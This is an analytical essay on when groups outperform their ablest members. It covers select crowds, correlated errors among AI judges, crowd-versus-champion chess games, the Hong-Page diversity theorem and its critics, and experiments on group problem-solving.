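If accuracy and variety both matter, a sensible compromise is to rank the judges by their past record and average only the top few. Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* describes this "select crowd" as an alternative to averaging everybody. Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick tested the method in simulations and on 90 existing data sets in *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014). They found that the average of five knowledgeable judges was very accurate across a wide range of conditions.

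A small calculation shows how five people can beat fifty. Suppose that 5 judges have a typical error of 10 and another 45 have a typical error of 40, all independent. The average of the best five has a typical error of 4.5, and the average of all fifty 5.4. The 45 weaker judges therefore make the result slightly worse. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.2, the gap widens to 6.0 against 17.2, and now even one of the good judges alone, at 10, beats the whole crowd. (Giving the weaker judges small weights would avoid the harm, but that also requires knowing who they are.)

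The select crowd also has an advantage over the single best judge. Past records are partly luck, so last year's most accurate forecaster may not be especially accurate this year. Finding five people who are probably good is much easier than identifying the best one with certainty, and averaging their judgments cancels some of their errors.

Forecasting tournaments have shown that some of these differences in record last. Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran a contest in predicting world events, and the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered thousands of volunteers. Each year they took roughly the most accurate 2%, named them superforecasters and put them in small teams. The superforecasters stayed well ahead the following year, when people who had merely been lucky would have slid back towards the average. Part of their lead came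 from working with other keen and able people, so it doesn't measure individual ability alone. Still, for questions about world events, knowing whose forecasts to pool helped a good deal.

This is evidence against isotropy in one respect, because many ordinary judges did not fully substitute for a few good ones. But it doesn't support relying on a single genius either. Among people of similar ability, adding the first few judges often improves the result a lot for the effort involved.

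### Models that make the same mistakes

AI models are convenient for measuring shared error because hundreds of them have answered the same questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at pairs of models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Among 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In another collection of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

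Models from the same company, or built on the same design, agreed more often in their errors. Accurate models also shared more errors than inaccurate ones, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. If this holds generally, the effective number of minds in a panel shrinks as its members improve. I'm not sure how much to conclude from this, because good models may get only the most misleading questions wrong, and a mistake in the answer key would make their agreement on the right answer count as a shared error.

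*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how such agreement affects a vote. Nine models from seven developers judged how one sentence relates to another, with the majority view of 100 people taken as the right answer. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so by the formula the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. With independent errors, the majority should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On two further sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, though identifying the best model requires knowing the right answers.

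Kohli estimates the effective number for panels of people at between 4.0 and 5.8. The comparison is probably biased in people's favor. Kohli drew ten labels at random from the pooled answers to each item, so the estimate leaves out any tendency of two particular people to make the same mistakes across items. The right answer was also the majority opinion of those same people.

A panel can outperform its members even when its effective number of votes is low. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns labels for products in online shops, 21 versions of AI judges were worth only 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed every one of them. Forecasters' errors can be more strongly correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the errors of three well-known models had a mean correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions, so the three were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

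The effective number is only a rough guide for votes, because correlations between pairs of people's errors don't determine how often the majority is right. Suppose three people answer four questions, and each gets two wrong. Ann is wrong on questions 1 and 2, and Bob on 1 and 3. If Carol is wrong on 1 and 4, the majority is right on three of the four questions. If she is wrong on 2 and 3 instead, the majority is right on only one. In both cases, each person is right half the time and the correlation between any two people's errors is zero.

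Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves a related point about the questions that every member gets wrong, which limit any method that selects one of the members' answers. All 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicts 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the size of the gap is uncertain, but a crowd can fail together on more questions than its pairwise correlations suggest.

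### Three world champions against the crowd

Chess has produced the most famous contests between one exceptional mind and many ordinary ones. In these games, a champion plays alone against a crowd that votes on each move over the internet. In an early game in 1996, Anatoly Karpov beat the voters easily.

Microsoft therefore gave the crowd much more help when it arranged a game between Garry Kasparov and "the World" in 1999. Kasparov, the highest-rated player alive, had White and 12 hours to choose each move. Four advisers aged between 14 and 19 (Étienne Bacrot, Florin Felecan, Irina Krush and Elisabeth Paehtz) then had 12 hours to write their recommendations, and the public had 18 hours to discuss the position on a forum and vote. The move with the most votes was played, even without a majority. The grandmaster Daniel King provided commentary. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries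 took part, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move.

Krush, who was 15, soon became the centre of the World's effort. On move 10 she found a queen move that had not appeared in any recorded game, and it won 53% of the vote. She then kept a tree of variations, adding the forum's suggestions and refutations each day so that people didn't have to repeat one another's work. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, including some where the other three advisers all preferred another move. On move 26 her choice won by 42.61% to 42.14%.

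A group of grandmasters in St Petersburg also published analysis. One of them, Alexander Khalifman, who won the world championship of the chess federation FIDE that summer, corresponded with Krush and found the important 18th move. Many voters used chess programs, which were useful for most of the game but worthless in the endgame. Kasparov at times consulted two other grandmasters, Yury Dokhoian and Boris Alterman.

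After 50 moves Kasparov had a queen and one pawn, and the World had a queen and two pawns. Later computer analysis showed that the position was a draw with best play. On move 54 the World followed Krush's advice and gave up a pawn, which lost by force. Bacrot had recommended a queen move that would have held. On move 58 Krush's advice reached the website late because of an e-mail mix-up, and the voters chose a weaker move, though Krush's move would also have lost. The next vote had to be cleaned up after people stuffed the ballot for a deliberate blunder. The World resigned after 62 moves and four months. Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game.

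Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, won a similar game on the website Chess.com in 2024 against a crowd of nearly 70,000.

The crowd did better in 2025. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, drew with the crowd after 32 moves and six weeks. Each side had 24 hours per move. The game used Freestyle rules, which shuffle the back-row pieces at the start, making memorised openings useless. Five coaches, including a grandmaster and two international masters, advised the crowd. The players cast 508,000 votes, about 16,000 per move, and wrote more than 30,000 forum comments. Chess.com's rules forbid help from chess engines, which are now far stronger than any human player, but nobody could supervise 143,000 people at home.

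The game nearly ended early. On the fifth move, 35% of the voters chose a bishop move that would have lost a piece for nothing, and it fell only 700 votes short of being played. Condorcet's theorem is least reassuring in cases like this, where a tempting mistake attracts many people at once. Afterwards the crowd became better organised. According to the coach Dane Mattson, they started to look for moves that could lose them the game, anticipate Carlsen's replies and aim for "maximum resistance". Carlsen thought he had been a little better after the opening, but said the crowd didn't give him a single chance from then on.

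### What the chess games are worth as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, took Kasparov's win as a sign that human minds combine inefficiently, a view he also holds about scientists. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) counted about 10¹⁸ synapses in the brains of the 5,000 voters and 10¹⁴ in Kasparov's, yet the voters lost. He argued that people can't copy a skill or a train of thought from one brain to another and have to convey everything through speech. He granted that most voters were too weak to contribute much, and that the World still played far better than its strongest individual members.

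Yudkowsky later added a footnote saying that Kasparov had been reading the World's forum during the game, so he knew what his opponents were planning while they knew nothing of his thinking. Yudkowsky wrote that this "weakens the degree of evidence substantially", and I think he was right. Kasparov admitted that he had used the forum to his advantage. Deliberating in public puts a crowd at a disadvantage against an opponent who can read the discussion, but a mathematical problem involves no such opponent.

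We should be cautious about the synapse count for other reasons too. Five thousand people voted, but for 41 consecutive moves they ratified the choice of one teenager, who was collecting the best ideas of a much smaller group. Most of the voters did little independent work, so counting their synapses hardly helps us estimate how many working minds it takes to equal Kasparov. The comparison with the World's strongest members is also doubtful, because Khalifman was one of the people helping, and it isn't obvious that the World played far better than he could have with the same time and computers. The loss was also narrow enough that the game could well have been a draw if the voters had listened to Bacrot on move 54. Yudkowsky's example would then have looked quite different, without any change in how well minds combine.

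A weaker version of his conclusion still holds. If the strength of 5,000 voters had simply added up, the World should have beaten Kasparov easily, so even one loss is good evidence that it didn't add up that way.

Even taken together, the three games are compatible with anything from equal strength to a very large gap between the crowd and the champions. If a crowd were exactly as strong as the champions, and each game had a 50% chance of a draw and a 25% chance of a win for either side, the crowd would still do no better than one draw and two losses about one time in nine. A crowd 600 rating points weaker, which would score about 3% of the points on average, would get at least one draw about one time in six.

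We also can't attribute the 2025 draw to the larger crowd, because the rules, the coaches and the opponent changed too, and playing for a draw is easier than having to win. Carlsen had already drawn a game against an online crowd in 2002, when he was 11. To measure the exchange rate between numbers and skill, we would need many games in which crowds of ten, a hundred and a thousand players with similar ratings face opponents of known strength, without engines or expert advisers.

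## Whether a diverse team beats a team of the ablest

Voters and forecasters combine finished answers, but members of a team can also improve one another's unfinished work, as members of the World's forum did when they extended and refuted Krush's variations. People who think differently may therefore reach an answer together that none of them would reach alone. The best-known model of this is by the economist Lu Hong and Scott Page, whose identity shows when variety helps an average.

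Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, imagined an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants on a hard problem, all of whom score between 60% and 90%. They described conditions under which a team of 20 applicants picked at random does better than a team of 20 top scorers.

### A small ring

In the model, a problem is a ring of positions. Each position represents a possible solution, such as an engine design, and has a value that measures how good the solution is. Each solver has a short list of step lengths. She looks ahead by the first length and moves there if the value is higher, then tries the next length. She keeps cycling through the list until none of her steps leads to a higher value. The next team member starts from the position she reached. The team stops when no member can improve on its position.

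Maya and Omar are searching for the highest value on a ring of six positions, which are worth 40, 70, 20, 30, 90 and 10. Maya tries steps of 1 and 2, and Omar tries steps of 3 and 5. Starting at position 1, Maya moves to position 2, which is worth 70. Her steps from there lead to 20 and 30, so she stops. Omar's step of 3 from position 2 leads to the 90.

| Starting position | Maya reaches | Omar reaches | Maya, then Omar |
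|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 40 | 90 |
| 2 | 70 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 4 | 90 | 40 | 90 |
| 5 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 6 | 70 | 90 | 90 |
| Average | 80 | 73.3 | 90 |

Apart from the best position, Maya gets stuck only at position 2 and Omar only at position 1, so together they always reach the 90, even though Omar is the weaker solver.

Suppose Noah replaces Omar. Noah tries Maya's two steps in the opposite order and also averages 80, but he gets stuck where she does, so the pair still averages 80. Petra tries a step of 4 and then a step of 1, and she also averages 80. She has a step that Maya lacks, but she too gets stuck at position 2, because her steps from there lead to values of 10 and 20. A team of Maya and Petra averages 80 whichever goes first.

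A position therefore stops a team only if it stops every member. If S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ are the members' sets of sticking points, the team's set is their intersection, S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ. Individual capacity and diversity both limit a collaboration, because capacity determines how many sticking points each member has and diversity determines how little they overlap. A newcomer's unusual method lets the team escape more positions only if it works at a position where everyone else is stuck.

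### The published scores

Hong and Page used a ring of 2,000 positions with random values between 0 and 100. Each solver had three different step lengths between 1 and 12, in a fixed order, which makes 1,320 possible solvers. In a typical run, the best solver averaged 87.3 over all starting positions and the worst 84.3. The ten best averaged 87.1 alone and 93.2 as a team. Ten solvers picked at random averaged only 85.6 alone, but 94.7 as a team. The averages over 50 runs were similar:

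| Team | The best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 members, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 members, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 members, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The result is easy to reproduce. Grim, Singer and colleagues ran the model on 1,000 random rings with teams of nine, and the random team won on 97.6% of them (*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, 2019).

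The best solvers lose to a random team because they are so alike. On one ring for which Grim and colleagues list the nine best, four use the steps 4, 5 and 12 in various orders, three use 2, 4 and 12, and two use 4, 6 and 12. Together they have only five of the twelve possible step lengths, while a random team of nine has about eleven on average. A team with m step lengths gets stuck at a position only if its value is higher than the m values within reach. On a random ring this happens with chance 1/(m + 1), which is one position in 6 for five lengths and one in 12 for eleven. The best solvers do better than this estimate because their steps suit their particular ring, but they still do worse than the random team.

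New members help mainly by bringing new step lengths, and the same calculation shows that a team soon has nearly all of them. Ten random solvers have all twelve lengths about 46% of the time and lack just one another 41% of the time. Even a team of all 1,320 solvers has only those twelve, so it can still get stuck at about 2,000/13, or 154, positions. Doubling the random team from 10 to 20 members raised its score by 0.19, while drawing ten solvers from a population that could look up to 20 positions ahead raised it by 1.55.

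In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve algorithms. She built teams with the greatest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure, and all of them did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

The trouble seems to lie in the measure, which compares two solvers' lists place by place. It counts (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, even though those solvers, like Maya and Noah, get stuck at exactly the same positions. A random team does well because it happens to cover most of the available methods. When Grim and colleagues instead built teams to include as many different step lengths as possible, these teams clearly beat the random ones. They report that Daniel Singer's *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) reached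 a similar conclusion.

### The theorem and its critics

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which became known by the slogan "diversity trumps ability". It makes these assumptions about a population of solvers:

- Every solver is competent, in the sense that she never ends at a worse position than she started from. Searching again from where she stopped doesn't help her.
- No solver reaches the best position from every start.
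- For every position except the best one, somebody in the population can improve on it.
- One solver has a higher average score than all the others.

Given these assumptions, a large enough random team will outperform a team of the same size made up of the best solvers from a much larger draw. The result depends mostly on the third assumption, which ensures that a large random team will include someone who can move on from each position, so the team always reaches the best one. The team of top solvers consists only of copies of the best solver, because the draw allows repeats. The copies all get stuck in the same places, so this team does no better than one solver, who sometimes fails to reach the best position.

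Thompson explained the argument with a die whose six faces each stand for a different solver. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a team containing all six. Throwing the die 10,000 times and keeping the best fifty solvers will almost certainly produce fifty copies of the best one. All six solvers, including the best, unsurprisingly outperform the best alone. The result also doesn't help employers, because they can't hire copies of the same applicant.

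She also found a gap in the theorem. If two positions have the same value, one solver may move from the first to the second and another may move back, so the group makes no progress. The theorem needs the further assumption that no two positions have the same value. Grim and colleagues consider this a minor correction and note that Page's 2007 book *The Difference* already included an assumption that closes the gap.

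Kuehn (2017) defended the theorem in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*. He called Thompson's mathematical criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to its validity and thought she failed to appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. However, he found her discussion of randomness valuable.

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, sided with Thompson and showed that the main conclusion follows in a few lines, without any probability or copying. Under the theorem's assumptions, all the solvers together always succeed, because someone can always improve on a wrong answer, while the best solver alone sometimes fails. He also pointed out the odd consequences that the large random team always agrees on the right answer and that a million Einsteins do no better than one. Likewise, 100 copies of the mathematician Terence Tao would do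 no better than one on a famous open problem about fluid flow, even though real copies could divide up the work or continue where another had run out of time.

With ties excluded, the theorem is valid. It is simple but still useful, because it shows that a team needs somebody who can make progress wherever the others are stuck. But Thompson and Romaniega are right that it doesn't justify hiring random applicants over the best ones, because it compares the random team with a team of clones. It also isn't evidence about isotropy between equal minds, because it assumes that extra copies of a mind add nothing, which is not true of language models.

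Romaniega also presents a theorem in which ability beats diversity, under assumptions he considers more realistic. So whether a diverse team or a team of the ablest does better on hard problems depends on which assumptions fit those problems.

### Positions that defeat everybody

The third assumption is the doubtful one. It requires that, for every solution except the best, someone in the population can improve on it. But everyone working on a hard problem may know the same techniques and have reached the same dead end.

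Hong and Page's own simulation violates this assumption, as Thompson pointed out. If solvers can look at most 20 positions ahead, everyone who lands on the second-highest value gets stuck there unless the highest lies within the next 20 positions. On a random ring of 2,000 positions, the chance that it does is about 1%. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the simulation, and Grim and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails for many such rings.

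A weaker result still holds. If a share r of the population can improve on a certain position, the formula for repeated attempts gives the chance that a random team includes at least one of them. For a better than even chance, the team needs 14 people if r is 5%, and 693 if r is 1 in 1,000. If r is zero, no team drawn from that population can improve on the position, so a single outsider with the right method is more useful than all of them.

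That outsider doesn't have to be a genius. On the small ring, Omar had a lower average than Maya and still got her past position 2. So when a group reaches its ceiling, adding more people with the same sticking points won't help, but the person it's missing doesn't have to be abler in general.

The model also assumes that every solver can tell which of two positions is better. In research, this is often unclear until the end. A mathematician may be unable to convince her colleagues that an unfamiliar approach is progress, and then they won't continue from it. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity*, a paper accepted by *Philosophy of Science* in 2025, criticises models of scientific communities for assuming that scientists with the same evidence agree on the value of each approach.

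Difficulty affects the value of diversity in two opposing ways. Reijula, in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, simulated communities of scientists and found that variety in how the scientists learned helped only when problems were hard enough. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research as showing that ability tends to matter more than diversity on difficult technical or mathematical problems. These findings are compatible. One person can finish an easy problem, so others have nothing to add. As a problem gets harder, a second approach becomes more useful, but fewer people can contribute one that works.

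### Problems on which skill carries over

The values on each ring in Hong and Page's simulation are random, so being good at one ring doesn't make a solver good at the next, and the best solvers aren't experts in the ordinary sense. Grim and colleagues suggest that they are better described as the luckiest. The best and worst of the 1,320 solvers also differed by only three points, so ability could make little difference.

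Grim and colleagues made smoother rings so that expertise could help. They assigned random values to some positions and joined those values with straight slopes, so that neighbouring positions had similar values. The smoothing factor is the average distance between the random values. On these rings, the same solvers tended to do well repeatedly. A step of 1 is useful for climbing any slope, and a step of 12 for jumping over a valley.

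With steps up to 12 and teams of nine, the random team won when the smoothing factor was below 4. The team of the best won when it was higher, but its lead was small. At a factor of 6, it scored 0.760 and the random team 0.756. Wallrich (2022), in *[Re] Groups of diverse problem-solvers outperform groups of highest-ability problem-solvers*, repeated this work and found more support for diversity, concluding in the title that diverse groups win "most of the time".

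Other details also affect which team wins. At a smoothing factor of 8, the random team regained the lead once solvers could take steps as long as 24, because the experts, being similar, then missed more of the available methods. Random teams also did better when all members searched from the same position at once and then moved to the best position anyone had found, instead of taking turns. Making the teams smaller favoured the experts. Teams that mixed experts with random solvers often beat both all-expert and all-random teams.

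Samuli Reijula and Jaakko Kuorikoski used a different kind of pattern, which they introduced in *The Diversity-Ability Trade-Off in Scientific Problem Solving* (2021). They hid a rising series of values in a ring of random ones, like a staircase that only solvers with the right step lengths can climb. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (2022), they report that teams of the ablest solvers did better than random teams when teams were small and on staircases that required few different step lengths. Random teams had a slight advantage when the team was large and the staircase required many different step lengths.

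They also modelled a problem as a string of yes-or-no choices, with solvers who try reversing particular choices. When the starting point and the order of moves were random, neither kind of team was consistently better. In teams of three, the newest member added more than the previous one 23% of the time, and in teams of eight, 12%. A new member's value depended on who was already there. This is a difficulty for isotropy, because a solver then has no fixed value to exchange for ability.

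These results come from simulations with very simple solvers, so the exact crossover points mean little for human teams, but the general lesson is plausible. Mathematical skill carries over from one problem to the next, so a small team should start with very able people. Once it has a few, someone who gets stuck in different places may help more than another expert with the same training.

### How communication makes minds alike

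A team can also lose its diversity while it works. If everybody hears about the most promising idea at once and starts to work on it, they drop the other ideas, and the one they chose may turn out to be a dead end.

In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated 100 solvers who copied their most successful contact if that contact was doing better, and otherwise tried a small change to their own solution. When everyone was connected to everyone, good solutions spread quickly and the group was ahead early on. With few connections, the group improved more slowly but ended up with better solutions to complex problems, because different solutions survived for longer.

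In *Agent-based models of collective intelligence*, Reia, Amado and Fontanari (2018) show how much solvers can gain or lose by copying. Their solvers worked on the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit. Only one of the roughly 3.6 million possible assignments of digits is correct. At each turn, a solver either swapped two digits at random or copied part of the assignment that came closest to a correct sum.

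Five solvers who copied about 96% of the time needed less than a thirtieth of the total work that independent solvers needed. By that measure, they finished as quickly as about 160 solvers working separately. In large groups, however, frequent copying could lead to much worse results than no communication at all, because many members ended up with the same nearly correct assignment, and anyone who moved away from it soon copied it again.

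Results from experiments with people are more mixed. In *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had groups of 16 search a hidden landscape for high payoffs. Well-connected groups did better, even though sparse networks were supposed to have the advantage on that kind of landscape. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) compared people who each built on the previous person's solution with people who worked separately and submitted the best result. Which method did better depended on the solvers' skill and the complexity of the problem.

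It may be best to communicate only some of the time. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (2018), Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and Lazer gave groups of three a route-planning problem. Groups whose members never saw one another's routes did worse on average than groups whose members always did, but they found the best route more often. Groups whose members saw one another's routes occasionally did about as well on average as those in constant contact, and found the best route about as often as those who worked apart.

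Who talks to whom also affects how well a group solves problems. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, found in simulations that it was best to mix people with different abilities but, in the long run, to keep people with similar knowledge together. This preserved the differences in knowledge between clusters, so the community still had different ideas to combine later.

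## How groups compare with their best member in experiments

In simulations, a team can reach a solution that no member would have found alone, because one member continues from where another got stuck. Psychologists have looked for this effect in real groups since at least the 1930s, usually by giving puzzles to small groups and to people working alone. Whether the groups do better depends heavily on what the researchers compare them with.

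### Three yardsticks

A group's performance can be compared with three standards. The easiest to beat is the group's average member, and a harder one is its best member, the person who would do best alone. Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014), in *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, call beating the average member weak synergy and beating the best member strong synergy. The third standard is the best result among an equal number of people who work separately, known as a nominal group.

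Suppose three people have chances of 10%, 20% and 60% of solving a certain kind of puzzle alone, an average of 30%. If they work separately, the probability that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 71.2%. If they work as a group and solve 65% of these puzzles, they beat both their average member and their best member, but they would have solved more by working separately and counting a puzzle as solved if any of them got it right.

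The third yardstick is the most informative about isotropy because the same number of minds work on each side, so any difference comes from working together. The comparison also depends on when the researchers pick the best person. Picking whoever did best on the puzzle itself sets a higher standard than picking someone beforehand from earlier tests, because the top scorer was probably lucky as well as able, while someone picked beforehand may have a bad day.

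### Catching mistakes and finding answers

In Marjorie Shaw's 1932 experiment, three of five groups solved the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, while all 21 people working alone failed. This was the closest the experiment came to showing a group solve what its members could not. If people's attempts were independent and a group succeeded only when at least one member could have solved the puzzle alone, the chance of every individual failing and at least three groups succeeding would be at most about 2.5%, whatever share of people can solve it alone. Working together therefore probably helped, but the evidence is weaker than the 2.5% suggests because this was the most striking result among several puzzles.

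No individual or group solved the last two problems that Shaw set. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* reports that most of the suggestions groups rejected on those problems were wrong, and that someone other than the proposer usually rejected them. The groups were good at catching mistakes, but that doesn't guarantee that a group will find a solution.

*Collective Versus Individual Induction* reports an experiment on discovering hidden rules. Groups of four did about as well as the best of four individuals at avoiding implausible hypotheses, but only matched the second-best at finding correct ones.

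In 1952, Taylor and Faust had individuals, pairs and groups of four play a version of twenty questions. According to AI Impacts, the pairs and the groups of four outperformed the individuals, but the groups of four did no better than the pairs. If the same four people had split into two pairs, they would at least have had two separate tries at each question.

How groups compare with individuals also depends on the kind of task. In a 1938 experiment by Thorndike, groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. *The Task Space* cites research in which groups came up with fewer creative ideas than the same people would have produced separately.

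### Process loss and the rule that truth wins

Such shortfalls are examples of Steiner's process loss. The three people described above could solve 71.2% of the puzzles, so if they solve only 65% together, their process loss is about 6 percentage points. This might happen because the person with the answer keeps quiet, the others outvote her, or everybody follows a bad suggestion and stops thinking about alternatives.

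On some tasks "truth wins", meaning that the group adopts the right answer as soon as one member has it. That member must be able to show that the answer is right, and the others must be able to follow the explanation. On the horse puzzle, for example, a member can show that the trader gained $20 by counting out his money on the table, but there is no comparable way to show that a hunch about next year's inflation is correct. Even on the horse puzzle, some groups did not adopt the right answer when a member had it.

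If a group always adopted a correct answer when one member found it, and members helped one another in no other way, the group would do exactly as well as the best of the same number of people working separately. To do better, members have to improve one another's unfinished work, by combining partial insights or correcting errors before they spread. Groups may adopt correct answers less reliably as problems get harder, because people who couldn't find a proof may be unable to follow one.

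Groups can reduce the loss by starting from their best member's work. In two experiments, Meslec and colleagues varied the rules groups used to make decisions. Groups were most likely to outperform their best member when an analogy led them to identify that member and build on that person's work.

### Three people and the ten letters

Some of the best evidence that groups can beat the third yardstick comes from a code-breaking puzzle. The experimenter secretly assigns the digits 0 to 9 to the letters A to J. On each trial, the solvers propose a sum in letters, such as A + B, and receive the answer in letters, such as DG. They then guess what one letter stands for and learn whether they are right. They try to work out the whole code in as few trials as possible. If the answer is DG, D must be 1, because two digits never add up to more than 18. Longer sums can reveal more, but they are harder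 to design and interpret.

*Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in which students worked on two such problems alone or in groups of two, three, four or five. *Three-person groups best for problem-solving* (Jarrett, 2006) gives the total number of students as 760. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals and proposed more complex equations. Pairs did no better than the best of two people working alone.

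Groups of three, four and five all beat the pairs but did not differ from one another, even though answers to the puzzle are easy to check. Laughlin and colleagues concluded that three people are necessary and sufficient to beat the best individuals on problems of this sort. The larger groups may have done no better partly because the code takes a minimum number of trials to solve, so a group already close to that minimum has little room to improve.

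*When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) repeated the comparison with 90 students, who worked in 10 trios, in 15 pairs, or alone. Anyone who hadn't broken the code after 10 trials counted as needing 11.

| Solvers | Average number of trials |
|---|---|
| One person | 9.67 |
| Pair | 8.87 |
| Best of two people working alone | 8.87 |
| Trio | 6.7 |
| Best of three people working alone | 8.5 |

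The trios needed about a fifth fewer trials than the best of three individuals, even though Wiley and Jensen picked those individuals after seeing their results. This may be partly because trios checked their equations better. Sixty percent of individuals and 53% of pairs wasted a trial on an equation that repeated an earlier one in some form, compared with 20% of trios. With so few groups, this difference could be due to chance.

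Wiley and Jensen counted students as skilled in mathematics if they could solve an algebra problem about two trains. Trios seemed to benefit from having one skilled member, while pairs with one skilled member did no better than pairs with none. Skilled students working alone performed well below the best groups. Each comparison rests on a handful of groups, and only one trio had no skilled member, so the results can't show how well three weak solvers would replace one strong one.

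Both experiments measured how quickly people broke the code. A trio that needs seven trials when a good individual needs eight or nine is more efficient, but it hasn't solved a problem its members couldn't solve alone.

### Making one task more complex

*Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) tested whether groups become more valuable as problems get harder by varying a single task. Comparing different puzzles can't easily show this, because the puzzles also differ in other ways. Participants assigned students to dormitory rooms to satisfy the students' preferences as far as possible, while obeying rules about who could live with or near whom. A simple version had six students, four rooms and two rules. A complex one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. The researchers ranked the versions by how long a computer program took to find the best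 assignment.

1,200 people recruited online did several of these tasks alone. Later, 828 of them returned for five more tasks of up to ten minutes each, either alone or in groups of three who could talk by text chat. The final comparison covered 196 groups and 234 individuals. Almaatouq and colleagues represented the best member by drawing three individuals at random from people with similar earlier results and taking the one who had done best in the first round. That person is easier for a group to beat than whoever of the three did best in the second round.

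How groups compared with the best individual depended on the measure. Groups' solutions scored higher than those of a randomly chosen individual, but about 0.08 standard deviations lower than those of the person with the highest earlier score. Groups' relative speed improved as the task became more complex, and on the most complex version they were as fast as the fastest individual. Groups were less efficient, measured as score divided by time, than the selected individuals on simple versions, but more efficient than all of them on the most complex one.

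Timestamps on every move showed why complexity mattered. At every level of complexity, groups lost about the same amount of time to exploring after they had found their best solution and to agreeing to submit. But on complex versions they reached their best solution sooner than individuals did, so the benefit of working in a group grew. Almaatouq and colleagues suspect that the members divided the work, but they couldn't rule out other explanations, such as a greater willingness to settle for a decent solution.

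This is weak evidence that numbers replace ability more easily on harder problems. The researchers measured efficiency by elapsed time, but a trio that takes as long as one person uses three times as much labour. The complex versions also had more pieces to move rather than requiring an idea that most people would miss, and nearly everyone did reasonably well on them. Average scores fell only from about 95% to 85% of the maximum between the simplest and the most complex versions, so we can learn little from the experiment about problems that most people fail to solve.

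The groups tried more assignments than individuals did, faster and over a wider range, but the best one they found was no better than the top individual's. They also failed to submit their best solution about 14% of the time, compared with 6% for the top scorers. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest that the top scorers may have understood the problem better and rejected poor assignments without trying them. If so, the extra searching by three people made up for most of one person's better understanding.

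### Whether groups have an intelligence of their own

Researchers have also asked whether some groups do well on many kinds of task, as some people do. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency with a general factor, g, which is what IQ tests mainly measure. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for an equivalent in 192 groups of two to five people, 699 people in all. The groups did short tasks that included solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgments and negotiating over resources.

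Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. A single factor, which the researchers named c, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores in the first study and 44% in the second, more than twice as much as the next factor. In the first study, c also predicted how well a group played checkers against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52.

Across both studies, c correlated surprisingly weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). It was more closely related to how well members could read emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26) and to how evenly they shared the conversation. The proportion of women also predicted c, largely because women did better on the test of reading emotions. On a building-design task in the second study, intelligence predicted the results of people working alone (0.33), but the average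 intelligence of a group's members did not reliably predict the group's result (0.18).

If this is right, organising a group well matters more than finding clever members. Woolley and colleagues thought it would be much easier to raise a group's intelligence than an individual's.

Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart groups of smart people*, tested the claim in three new studies with 312 people and reached the opposite conclusion. They attributed about 80% of the differences in group performance to individual IQ. By comparison, a correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2% of the variation (0.15 squared). The two figures come from different statistical models, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

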